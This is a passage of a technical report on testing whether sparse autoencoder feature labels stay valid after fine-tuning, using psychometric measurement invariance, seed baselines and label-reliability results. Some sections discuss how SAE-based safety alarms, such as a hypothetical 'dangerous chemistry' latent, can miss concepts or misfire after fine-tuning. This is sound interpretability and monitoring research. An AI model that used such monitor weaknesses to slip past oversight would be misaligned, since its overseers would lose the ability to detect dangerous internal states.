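| Strict | Equal error variances | Leftover error has the same size and pattern | The dictionary misses more of each activation |

The earlier case, in which fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, is purely a scalar failure. The decoder directions still match, but the correct offset changes. In a made-up example, a homework question that scored 1.7 before fine-tuning, below the alarm threshold of 2.0, might score 2.2 afterward if the old offset is still used. It would then set off the alarm even though the model represents no more danger than before.

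The basic factor model has no thresholds, but an SAE's thresholds fit best at the scalar level, because a shift in the offset has the same effect as a shift in the threshold. Psychologists also calculate a person's factor scores from the loadings, whereas an SAE calculates activations with a separately trained encoder, whose directions can differ a good deal from the decoder's. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compared the two directions of each latent in public dictionaries. The average cosine in Gemma 2 9B was about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was well below the Gemma values. Two latents with matching decoders may therefore still detect different things.

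Researchers already run part of the metric test, usually without calling it that. A decoder direction is a list of loadings, so the "decoder cosine" between two directions is Tucker's congruence coefficient computed over the activation's coordinates. *semanticfa* (2026) traces this measure to a description by Burt in 1948.

The psychologists' cut-offs don't carry over easily to a model's features. With ten questions, the cosine between two random lists of loadings is typically about 0.3 from zero. With 4,096 coordinates, it is about 0.016, and even the best match among 16,000 random directions reaches only about 0.06. Real activations favour some directions over others, so the true chance level is higher, but a cosine of 0.5 probably still reflects some real relationship, even though the directions are 60 degrees apart. Even at 0.95, where psychologists would call two factors equal, a unit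 vector along one direction has a component of length 0.31 perpendicular to the other.

Metric invariance requires the loadings to be equal, and even a perfect cosine shows only that they are proportional. Researchers usually scale every decoder direction to length 1, which moves any difference in length into $z$. If a latent fires twice as strongly after fine-tuning, we therefore can't tell from the decoder whether the model represents twice as much of the concept or represents the same amount with a vector twice as long.

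### Latents as test items

On the other reading, the construct is whatever the label names, and the latent is an item that the model "passes" when the latent fires. The latent is free of DIF if

$$P(\text{latent fires} \mid \text{concept}, \text{model}) = P(\text{latent fires} \mid \text{concept}).$$

This has to hold both where the concept is present and where it is absent. In the earlier invented chemistry example, the latent had DIF when its threshold moved, because both rates rose, but not when only the concept became more common.

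Tian, Tian and Hu measured half of this for one model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). Using a dictionary of a million latents, they collected 15 texts that activated each latent, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations don't explain much of this, since human judges called 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts.

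A latent can have a good label and still miss many instances of its concept, even before fine-tuning. An invariance test should therefore compare the two models' miss rates without requiring either to be zero. It also needs texts without the concept to measure false alarms, which Tian and colleagues did not measure.

The hard part is deciding what "concept" refers to in the formula. It could be a property of the text, such as "this chat asks how to make a poison", or a property of the model's state while it processes the text. Psychologists mean a property of the person, not of the question sheet. Suppose safety training leads a model to represent possible misuse whenever someone mentions bleach. The misuse latent will appear to give new false alarms on cleaning questions if researchers sort the chats by topic, but its activations will be correct if they sort by the model's internal state,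 because that state has changed.

Topic is the right choice for a company that wants an alarm for certain requests, because the company cares about the requests themselves. To support a claim about what the model represents, researchers need evidence about the model's state from a source other than the latent under test, such as a probe, several other latents, or the model's behaviour. This is the anchor problem again, and running identical texts through both models doesn't remove it.

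Finding DIF also doesn't show that it matters. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, notes that a statistically significant difference may be too small to affect scores or decisions, and that researchers need further evidence to identify its source. With millions of tokens, even a rise from 80.0% to 80.2% can be statistically significant.

### How a direction can stay put while its meaning changes

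Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity place no limits on each other. They measure activation similarity as the cosine between two latents' lists of firing strengths. If $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the two strengths on token $t$, the similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2 \,\sum_t v_t^2}},$$

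which is 0 if they never fire together and 1 if their strengths are always proportional.

The proof uses two small constructions. In one, every activation is some amount of a single direction. One latent fires when the amount is 2 or less, and another fires when it is more than 2. Both write the same direction, so their decoder cosine is 1, but they never fire on the same token, so their activation similarity is 0. In the other, every activation contains equal amounts of two perpendicular directions, and each direction has its own latent. The latents always fire together, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so FVU doesn't show that the two measures disagree.

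Fine-tuning can change either a feature's direction or what triggers it while leaving the other intact. A model might keep its "dangerous chemistry" direction but start adding it for every safety warning, including warnings about ladders. The metric test would pass because the direction hasn't changed, but the label would be wrong. Fine-tuning might instead rotate the direction while the same chats continue to trigger the feature. A dictionary retrained on the new model would then have a latent that fits the old label, but steering with the old direction would push the model the wrong way.

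*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. Bal trained a tiny network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, trained SAEs on it, and matched each feature to the latent with the closest decoder direction. All 22 features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90. Even so, two of the 22 matched latents in a well-trained SAE never fired when their feature was present. In a degraded SAE, the same was true of 17, including some with a cosine of almost exactly 1. In a published GPT-2 small dictionary, only seven of 83 concepts had a good match, and one of those seven failed in the same way.

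Ignoring the sign of the cosine during matching caused part of the trouble. The tiny network sometimes stored two features in opposite directions along one line. A latent that pointed along the line matched both features but could fire for only one of them. Researchers could still steer the other feature well by pushing along that line, even though the latent was useless for detecting it. Keeping the sign would prevent these matches, but not the matches in the degraded SAE where latents failed because other latents outscored them.

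Within one model, latents with similar decoder directions usually fire similarly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. Decoder cosine is therefore a sensible shortcut for comparing dictionaries of one model. But both dictionaries described the same activations, and fine-tuning changes the activations, so using the shortcut to compare features before and after fine-tuning needs new evidence.

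Both measures can fail to reflect a latent's effect on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues also construct two latents whose decoder directions are nearly parallel but have opposite effects, because later layers respond only to the small difference between the directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matches latents in a vision model by their effects on the output, but does not establish whether a matched latent keeps its name.

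### Two advantages over questionnaires

Psychologists who compare women with men, or Poland with Germany, have different people in each group, but interpretability researchers can run exactly the same text through the base and fine-tuned models and compare them token by token. Unlike repeated tests of people, these comparisons aren't affected by fatigue, memory of the questions or dropout, and a million more tokens cost little.

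Researchers with access to a model's weights can also add a latent's direction to the activations, or remove it, and measure how the output changes, whereas nobody can set a patient's anxiety to a chosen level and see how their answers change. Researchers can use the same access to check the invariance test itself by adding a known vector to every activation of the base model. A sound test should then show a scalar failure of the right size and no metric failure.

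### Where the analogy breaks down

The most serious problem is that dictionaries aren't unique. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* explains that even in ordinary factor analysis, researchers can't recover the loadings from the data if they let every item depend on every factor, because rotated factors fit the data equally well. They avoid this by deciding in advance that some loadings are zero. Researchers don't choose such zeros in advance for an SAE, and it usually has many more latents than the activation has coordinates, while a questionnaire has fewer factors than questions.

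*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows the effect on a linear autoencoder with perpendicular decoder directions. Rotating the decoder by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, so that $W' = WQ$, gives

$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}.$$

Rotating the dictionary by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and changing the code from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$ leaves every reconstruction the same. A latent that fired alone with strength 1 might become two latents that fire with strength 0.71 each. SAEs reduce this ambiguity because they keep few latents active, and most rotations would make the code less sparse. Some ambiguity remains, so a new dictionary for the fine-tuned model can differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

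Keeping the old dictionary avoids that difficulty, but the decoder directions are then equal only because they were held fixed. Psychologists would call this the constrained model, and its fit is informative only when compared with the fit of an unconstrained model, here a dictionary trained on the new activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used an unchanged SAE to study four fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, and treated any change in the latents as a genuine shift in representation because the SAE itself had not adapted. The activations had certainly shifted, but an unchanged dictionary doesn't establish whether a change in a given latent reflects more of its concept, a shifted zero point or a new meaning.

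*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) proves that statisticians working with several datasets can identify which measurements depend on shared factors and which depend on factors specific to one study. The proof's assumptions include "anchor features", which are measurements that depend on only one factor. In a model, an anchor feature would be an activation coordinate that reflects a single concept. Superposition makes such coordinates scarce, so this approach probably won't transfer to language models.

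Sparse codes also make invariance harder to test. Factor scores usually vary continuously above and below an average, but a latent is at zero on almost every token and can't go lower. If it fires on one token in 100,000, a million tokens provide about ten useful observations. A model could also represent a concept even less than before on some text without any change in the latent, which is already at zero. The leftover error violates the factor model's assumption of independent noise. It may contain whole concepts that the dictionary never learned, so a missing latent can cause a failure at the strict level.

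Using more text also doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. A psychologist who compares 400 patients with 400 healthy people can generalise to other patients, but a researcher who compares one base model with one fine-tuned model on 100 million tokens learns a lot about that pair and little about fine-tuning in general. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared five dictionaries for one tiny model on two topics, the uncertainty from the random starting points was about twice the uncertainty from the choice of documents (standard errors of 0.0038 and 0.0018). Fine-tuning adds its own variation, so a general claim also needs several fine-tuning runs.

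Models from different families have no shared coordinates. Llama and Gemma activations may not have the same number of dimensions, and even if they did, their coordinates wouldn't correspond. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) explains that one can transform a network's hidden vectors and adjust the next weights to compensate, which leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the cosines between the vectors.

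In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) rotated the internal coordinates of five language models and adjusted the weights to keep their outputs the same. Karasan then applied parallel analysis, a standard method that counts the components of the data that stand out against shuffled data. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of contexts. Decisions based on the count about whether a text contained the evidence needed to answer a question changed in 26% of cases. Repeating the analysis with new random shuffles and no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions. The rotations did not affect scores computed only from inner products between activations.

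Karasan didn't test SAEs, but we can work out how rotation affects them. If someone rotates a model's coordinates and keeps the old dictionary, the labels become useless even though the model behaves identically. If they rotate the dictionary too, every latent fires exactly as before. A low decoder cosine between two separately trained models is therefore no evidence that their features differ. Decoder cosine is more informative when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's coordinates and nothing obvious in ordinary fine-tuning would rotate them all. To compare models from different families, researchers have to learn a mapping between the two spaces first, or use the item test, which needs only a record of when each latent fires.

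In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm for a task without specifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether the two sets of variants can be told apart by their internal representations. This method suits questions about tasks, but it can't show whether a particular feature's label is still true.

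### What is published and what is new

Published work already provides the components, including the SAE and factor equations, decoder cosines, activation similarity and the sensitivity test for one model. Assigning a dictionary's parts to the four levels is this report's proposal, as is using DIF to test a label before and after fine-tuning. Neither has been used and tested as much as the psychological methods it is based on.

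Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* that measurement invariance methods "cannot be applied directly" to neural networks because they are built around statistical models such as confirmatory factor analysis. This objection is fair for a network on its own, which has no factors or loadings to compare. An SAE supplies a model of roughly this kind, so the objection now applies mainly to the ways SAEs differ from such models.

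*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied DIF analysis to language models' outputs on benchmark questions in different languages. On MGSM, a set of maths problems, an average of 48.3% of the items tested in each language showed significant DIF relative to English. These items have right answers, which makes the construct easier to measure than "dangerous chemistry".

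The closest precedent for defining invariance in a model's internals is Mechanistic Validity, a 2026 framework for judging claims about circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular computation. *Criterion M2 — Invariance* requires a measuring instrument to give comparable results across model sizes and families before anyone claims that a mechanism generalises. For example, a classifier that learned to recognise circuit components in GPT-2 small should do better than chance on another model. Scores should also not vary significantly between prompt templates, but because the test for this is passed if $p > 0.05$, a researcher can pass it by using too few prompts to detect a difference.

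The framework's *Measurement Theory* page defines configural, metric and scalar invariance for circuit scores and requires at least metric invariance for comparisons between models. It calls full testing "a substantial undertaking" and suggests instead subtracting an untrained copy's score from each model's score. In its example, GPT-2 small gains 0.04 over an untrained baseline of 0.44, and Pythia gains 0.02 over a baseline of 0.29. Subtraction is an easy and useful correction for scales that start from different zeros, but it doesn't correct for different units. If the same amount of mechanism raises the score twice as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia, two equally strong mechanisms would produce these gains.

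## How much do dictionaries differ when the model has not changed?

Two dictionaries trained on the same model and the same text can differ in most of their latents just because they used different random seeds, which determine their starting weights. Any comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned one therefore needs a seed baseline, which is the difference that appears when only the seed changes. Without it, differences caused by the seed could be mistaken for effects of fine-tuning.

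### How researchers match latents

Latents have no natural order, so latent 812 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 812 in another. To compare two dictionaries, researchers first compare every latent in one with every latent in the other, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. For two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each, that is about a billion comparisons.

They then choose a partner for each latent. The simplest rule takes the most similar latent in the other dictionary, so several latents can end up with the same partner. A stricter rule gives each latent a partner of its own, using the pairing $\pi$ that maximises

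$$\sum_i \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

where $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder directions of the two dictionaries. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. In the invented example below, A1 and A2 are both most similar to B1.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The one-to-one rule pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.60 + 0.85 is more than 0.90 + 0.30. Researchers then count a pair as the same feature if its cosine similarity reaches a threshold, commonly 0.7. A1 therefore has a match under the simple rule, which pairs it with B1 at 0.90, but not under the one-to-one rule, which pairs it with B2 at 0.60.

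Such cases are rare in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) got almost the same share of matched latents with either rule. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the two rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found a 98% overlap between the sets of matched latents.

The cosine threshold for counting two latents as a match matters more. Matches at a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, aren't due to chance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by randomly rotating one dictionary, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7. But raising the threshold lowered the share of reproducible latents in every type of dictionary that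 Gerasimov and colleagues tried, so it is best to report results at several thresholds.

Researchers can also match latents by their activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched dictionaries for a vision model first by decoder cosine and then by how strongly each latent fired on 50,000 images. Both ways of matching ranked the training methods in the same order. Lim and colleagues matched latents by decoder cosine and then compared their activations. The median correlation between the activations of stable latents and those of their best matches was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best matches.

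A pair can pass the usual threshold and still be a poor substitute for each other. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* measures how far apart two latents' contributions to the activations are, relative to the size of the first:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity (also a cosine), and $r$ is the second latent's overall firing strength divided by the first's. The error is 0 if the contributions are identical and 1 if the second latent never fires. For two equally strong latents with both cosines at 0.7, the error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 1.02, slightly worse than if the second latent never fired. With both cosines at 0.9, the error is still 0.38.

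The same study removed latents from vision models and compared the effect on the output with the effect of removing their matches in a dictionary trained with another seed. The two effects were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and for none of the pairs when the matches were shuffled at random.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK dictionaries on the same data in the same order, with different seeds. By their strict definition, a latent was shared only if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same latent in the other dictionary, with both cosine similarities above 0.7. Only about 30% of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between dictionaries of 32,768 latents for the much smaller Pythia 160M. When they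 trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents have good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label got a detection score of 0.87. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a label about single characters inside longer words.

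The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them fire per token, and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty (a penalty on total activation) were more reproducible than TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Other work shows that the baseline can vary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a dictionary of only 15 latents for a reasoning model, and nearly all of them recurred. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries trained with different seeds for Gemini, at three dictionary sizes.

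| Model | Latents | No match in a second run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | 7% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |
| Gemini | 512 | 8% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| Gemini | 4,096 | 13% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 25% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Gemini | 32,768 | 46% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
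| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 58% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 70% | Paulo and Belrose |

The matching rules differ somewhat between rows, and the last two rows use the strictest, so the table gives only a rough idea of the effect of size. It does show that there is no general baseline, so researchers have to measure one for their own model, layer and type of dictionary.

Anyone comparing dictionaries also needs to know whether they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope collection used the same random seed, and they suspect that this explains another team's success in matching latents between layers. Two dictionaries with the same starting weights may match partly because neither has moved far from them. If the base and fine-tuned dictionaries share starting weights, the baseline dictionaries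 trained on the unchanged model should share theirs too, and differ in something else, such as the training text.

### Which latents are stable?

With a single pair of runs, one can't tell a latent that nearly always recurs from one that happened to recur once. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they estimated the probability that it recurs:

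$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a latent at cosine} \ge 0.7}{95}.$$

They called a latent stable if this was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About half the latents were stable and 8 to 10% were unstable. The average was 0.75, hence the 25% in the table.

Deleting stable latents from the reconstruction damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than deleting unstable ones did. Unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), but the test more than made up for this by deleting four unstable latents for every stable one.

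The labels of stable and unstable latents also differ. Among latents with well-scoring labels, "substring" appears in 39% of the labels of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. An unstable latent might fire on words that begin with "Tor", and a stable one on "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the labels alone 88% of the time. A "dangerous chemistry" latent sounds more like a stable latent, but it would probably fire rarely, which is more typical of unstable ones, so its stability needs checking.

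Different runs seem to find the same region for their unstable latents but divide it up differently, so these latents are not simply noise. Their directions occupy fewer dimensions than the same number of stable ones (roughly 59 to 65% of the space, against 80%), and the space they occupy closely resembles the one they occupy in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the other 80, but the 20 in the plane were recovered only about a quarter of the time. This mechanism can therefore produce unstable latents, though real models may have other causes too. If a latent goes missing after fine-tuning, researchers should check whether a handful of new latents together replace it before concluding that the model has lost the concept.

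Few people can do 96 runs, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run, using six statistics that take little compute. The best was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent from Pythia 70M, ranking by crowding placed the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency and 87% for all six statistics together.

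The latents that recurred were the crowded ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, that every run would find an isolated direction and that a crowded region would leave more room for runs to differ. In the most crowded tenth of latents, the activations of matched pairs agreed even better, with a correlation of 0.95, which suggests that crowded latents don't pass the threshold only because they have many near neighbours to match with. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run needs to represent.

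The predictor also worked on larger Pythia models, and on GPT-2 after the statistics were rescaled. It could therefore help flag doubtful latents in a public dictionary that is available for only one seed. But it can't fix a dictionary with few stable latents. The stable share fell from 64% to 3% when 256 latents fired per token instead of 64.

### Training data and massive activations

A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately long before its latents become reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with versions trained on 500 million. By 25 million, reconstruction was generally close to that of the full-data version. But in one design for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the full-data dictionary at 5 million activations, and only 29%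 at 50 million. Someone who compares a well-trained dictionary for the base model with one trained on much less data for the fine-tuned model could lose most of the matches because of the difference in training data alone. More data helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

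Massive activations also cause trouble. These are extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at the first token of a text, and they can put nearly all the variance of a layer's activations along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

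A TopK dictionary can build this huge component from many different sets of latents, as long as their other components cancel out. Nothing in the training objective favours one set, so each run learns its own. Deleting any one of these latents breaks the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, which makes the latent look important. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 latents whose deletion did the most harm had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

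This is compatible with the finding that stable latents carry most of the signal. The latents involved make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and over all latents Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility. Stable latents can matter more on average even if almost all the latents in a "top 50" list are specific to one seed.

Massive activations also make FVU misleading. If a share $w_1$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the dictionary reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

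$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan recommend removing that direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The share for whole dictionaries stayed at 44–68%, so most of the seed baseline has other causes.

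### Labels are measurements with error

Even if a latent recurs exactly, its label score may not. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the labelling process at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which psychologists use for the same purpose:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

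The numerator measures how much scores differ between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ measures how much one latent's score changes between repetitions. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia 160M | Detection, Apertus 8B | Fuzzing, Pythia 160M | Fuzzing, Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
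| Model that writes the label | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Random sample of activating texts | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Source of the texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Detection scores changed little when the label was reworded but a lot when the researchers drew a new sample of texts from the same source. The top ten latents by detection score in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Across all the metrics, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the dictionary did. The labels stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot.

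A low ICC can also mean that the latents' true scores don't differ much. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.0025 / 0.0125 = 0.2, but the average over 250 latents has a standard error of only about 0.007. This fits a result in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin scored a single Gemma 2 2B dictionary five times with different seeds, and the average label score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

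Label scores are therefore reasonably reliable for whole dictionaries but much less so for single latents, which are what an invariance test compares. If the score for "dangerous chemistry" falls from 0.85 to 0.70 after fine-tuning, the drop may come only from using a different sample of texts. Researchers should first score the latent several times on the base model to see how much its score varies without fine-tuning.

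A label can also be accurate for some kinds of text and not for others. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Software can convert one alphabet into the other without changing the words or their meaning. For 300 sentences, Karne selected latents in Gemma 3 27B that had labels about content and fired on both the English version and a Russian paraphrase. The table shows how often these latents failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

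| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 15% | 7% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 21% | 26% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21% | 35% |

The comparison between English and Serbian exaggerates the gap, because Karne selected only latents that fire on English. The comparison between the alphabets is fair, since Karne did not use Serbian text in either alphabet for selection. In the psychologists' terms, the deep-layer latents show DIF between alphabets within one unchanged model. Karne did not test whether another, more general latent fires in their place. An alarm based on such a deep-layer latent could go off less often simply because more users had started writing in Cyrillic. Even when a comparison before and after fine-tuning uses identical texts, its result may hold only for the languages in those texts.

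### Dictionaries with random parts

Good labels don't prove that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested dictionaries on artificial data with 3,200 known features of very unequal frequency. Three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

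They then trained restricted dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This dictionary's labels scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal dictionary, and it worked as well or better for editing facts in the model's output.

That restriction still leaves room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a learned component of length 0.6, though random directions in this space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Dictionaries with completely fixed decoder directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variance instead of 85% in one design and scoring about 0.6 on editing instead of 0.73. They could still match normal dictionaries at picking out a concept with a single latent. With fixed encoder directions, only about 30% of latents had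 labels that scored above 0.7. So training does improve the dictionaries, but the standard scores reflect surprisingly little of that improvement.

Comparing dictionaries across seeds is a better check than scoring their labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, many labels still scored well, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, no latent had a match with the same effect in a dictionary with random decoder directions. A study of fine-tuning should include a random control to show that features can fail its test.

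### What a missing match shows

A researcher can't infer anything about fine-tuning from the share of unmatched latents without knowing what share goes unmatched when only the seed changes. Suppose 20% of the latents in a base model's dictionary have no match in a dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model. If the dictionaries are like the 512-latent one for Gemini, where 8% go unmatched between seeds, that is 12 points more than expected. If they are like the one for Llama 3 8B, where 70% go unmatched, 20% is remarkably low, and the researcher should suspect that the two dictionaries started from the same weights.

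Stable latents allow a sharper test of whether fine-tuning changed the model's features. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, about 8,500 latents recur in at least 95% of runs. Even if fine-tuning changed nothing, up to 5% of these, or about 425, could be missing from one new dictionary. If the researcher trains three dictionaries on the fine-tuned model with independent seeds, the number of latents expected to be missing from all three by chance is at most about one ($8{,}500 \times 0.05^3$).

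Fine-tuning has its own random seed, which affects the order of the data and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and found that benchmark scores varied about twice as much as expected from the usual margin of error for 1,000 questions.

Real effects can be hard to see above this noise. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used SAEs to compare models deliberately given an odd behaviour with the models they came from. On 50 generic prompts, only one of twelve fine-tuned variants had a number of relevant latents above the noise level. For one of the two behaviours, the signal was much clearer when the prompts were chosen to trigger it.

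Using one frozen dictionary for both models avoids differences caused by training a second dictionary from another seed. This is the better design for following a known latent over time, provided that the dictionary still fits the fine-tuned model. But a frozen dictionary has no latent for a concept that fine-tuning introduced, and its labels are as unreliable as before.

Freezing the dictionary holds the seed constant, but another seed might have given a different answer. If "dangerous chemistry" is an unstable latent, a different run might have split the same region into one latent for poisons and another for explosives, and fine-tuning might have raised one and lowered the other. Researchers can test this by training two or three dictionaries on the base model with different seeds, freezing them, and checking whether matching latents change in the same way after fine-tuning.

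## Does a dictionary trained before fine-tuning still fit afterwards?

A frozen dictionary is useful only if it can still rebuild the fine-tuned model's activations. After ordinary chat training it usually can, though somewhat less accurately than a dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model. It can fail badly when training changes the activations a lot. Even a good fit doesn't show that the feature labels are still accurate.

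### Chat models

In 2024, researchers tested three pairs of base and chat models: Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. For each pair, they trained one dictionary on a middle layer of the base model and another on a middle layer of the chat model. Both dictionaries used text from the Pile, a large public collection. The table shows how well each dictionary worked on the chat model.

| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Loss recovered | Rise in prediction loss | FVU | Active latents per token |
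|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | chat model | 99.01% | 0.08 | 0.31 | 101 |
| Mistral 7B | base model | 98.85% | 0.10 | 0.39 | 126 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat model | 95.75% | 0.43 | 0.24 | 27 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base model | 97.64% | 0.24 | 0.41 | 18 |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat model | 99.40% | 0.06 | 0.21 | 60 |
| Gemma v1 2B | base model | 25.32% | 6.99 | 16 | 219 |

Recovered loss makes gaps between dictionaries look smaller than they are. On Mistral, the old dictionary recovered almost as much of the loss as the new one, but it left over a quarter more variance unexplained and used 25 more latents per token. *SharedSAE* (2026), which fits one dictionary to several models, measures recovered loss against a baseline that replaces activations with their average instead of zero. It also divides each model's explained variance by that of a dictionary trained for that model alone. On that second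 measure, the old Mistral dictionary would score 61% / 69%, or about 88%.

The Qwen rows show that the two measures can rank the dictionaries differently. The old dictionary reconstructed the activations less accurately, but the model predicted text better when it ran on that dictionary's reconstructions.

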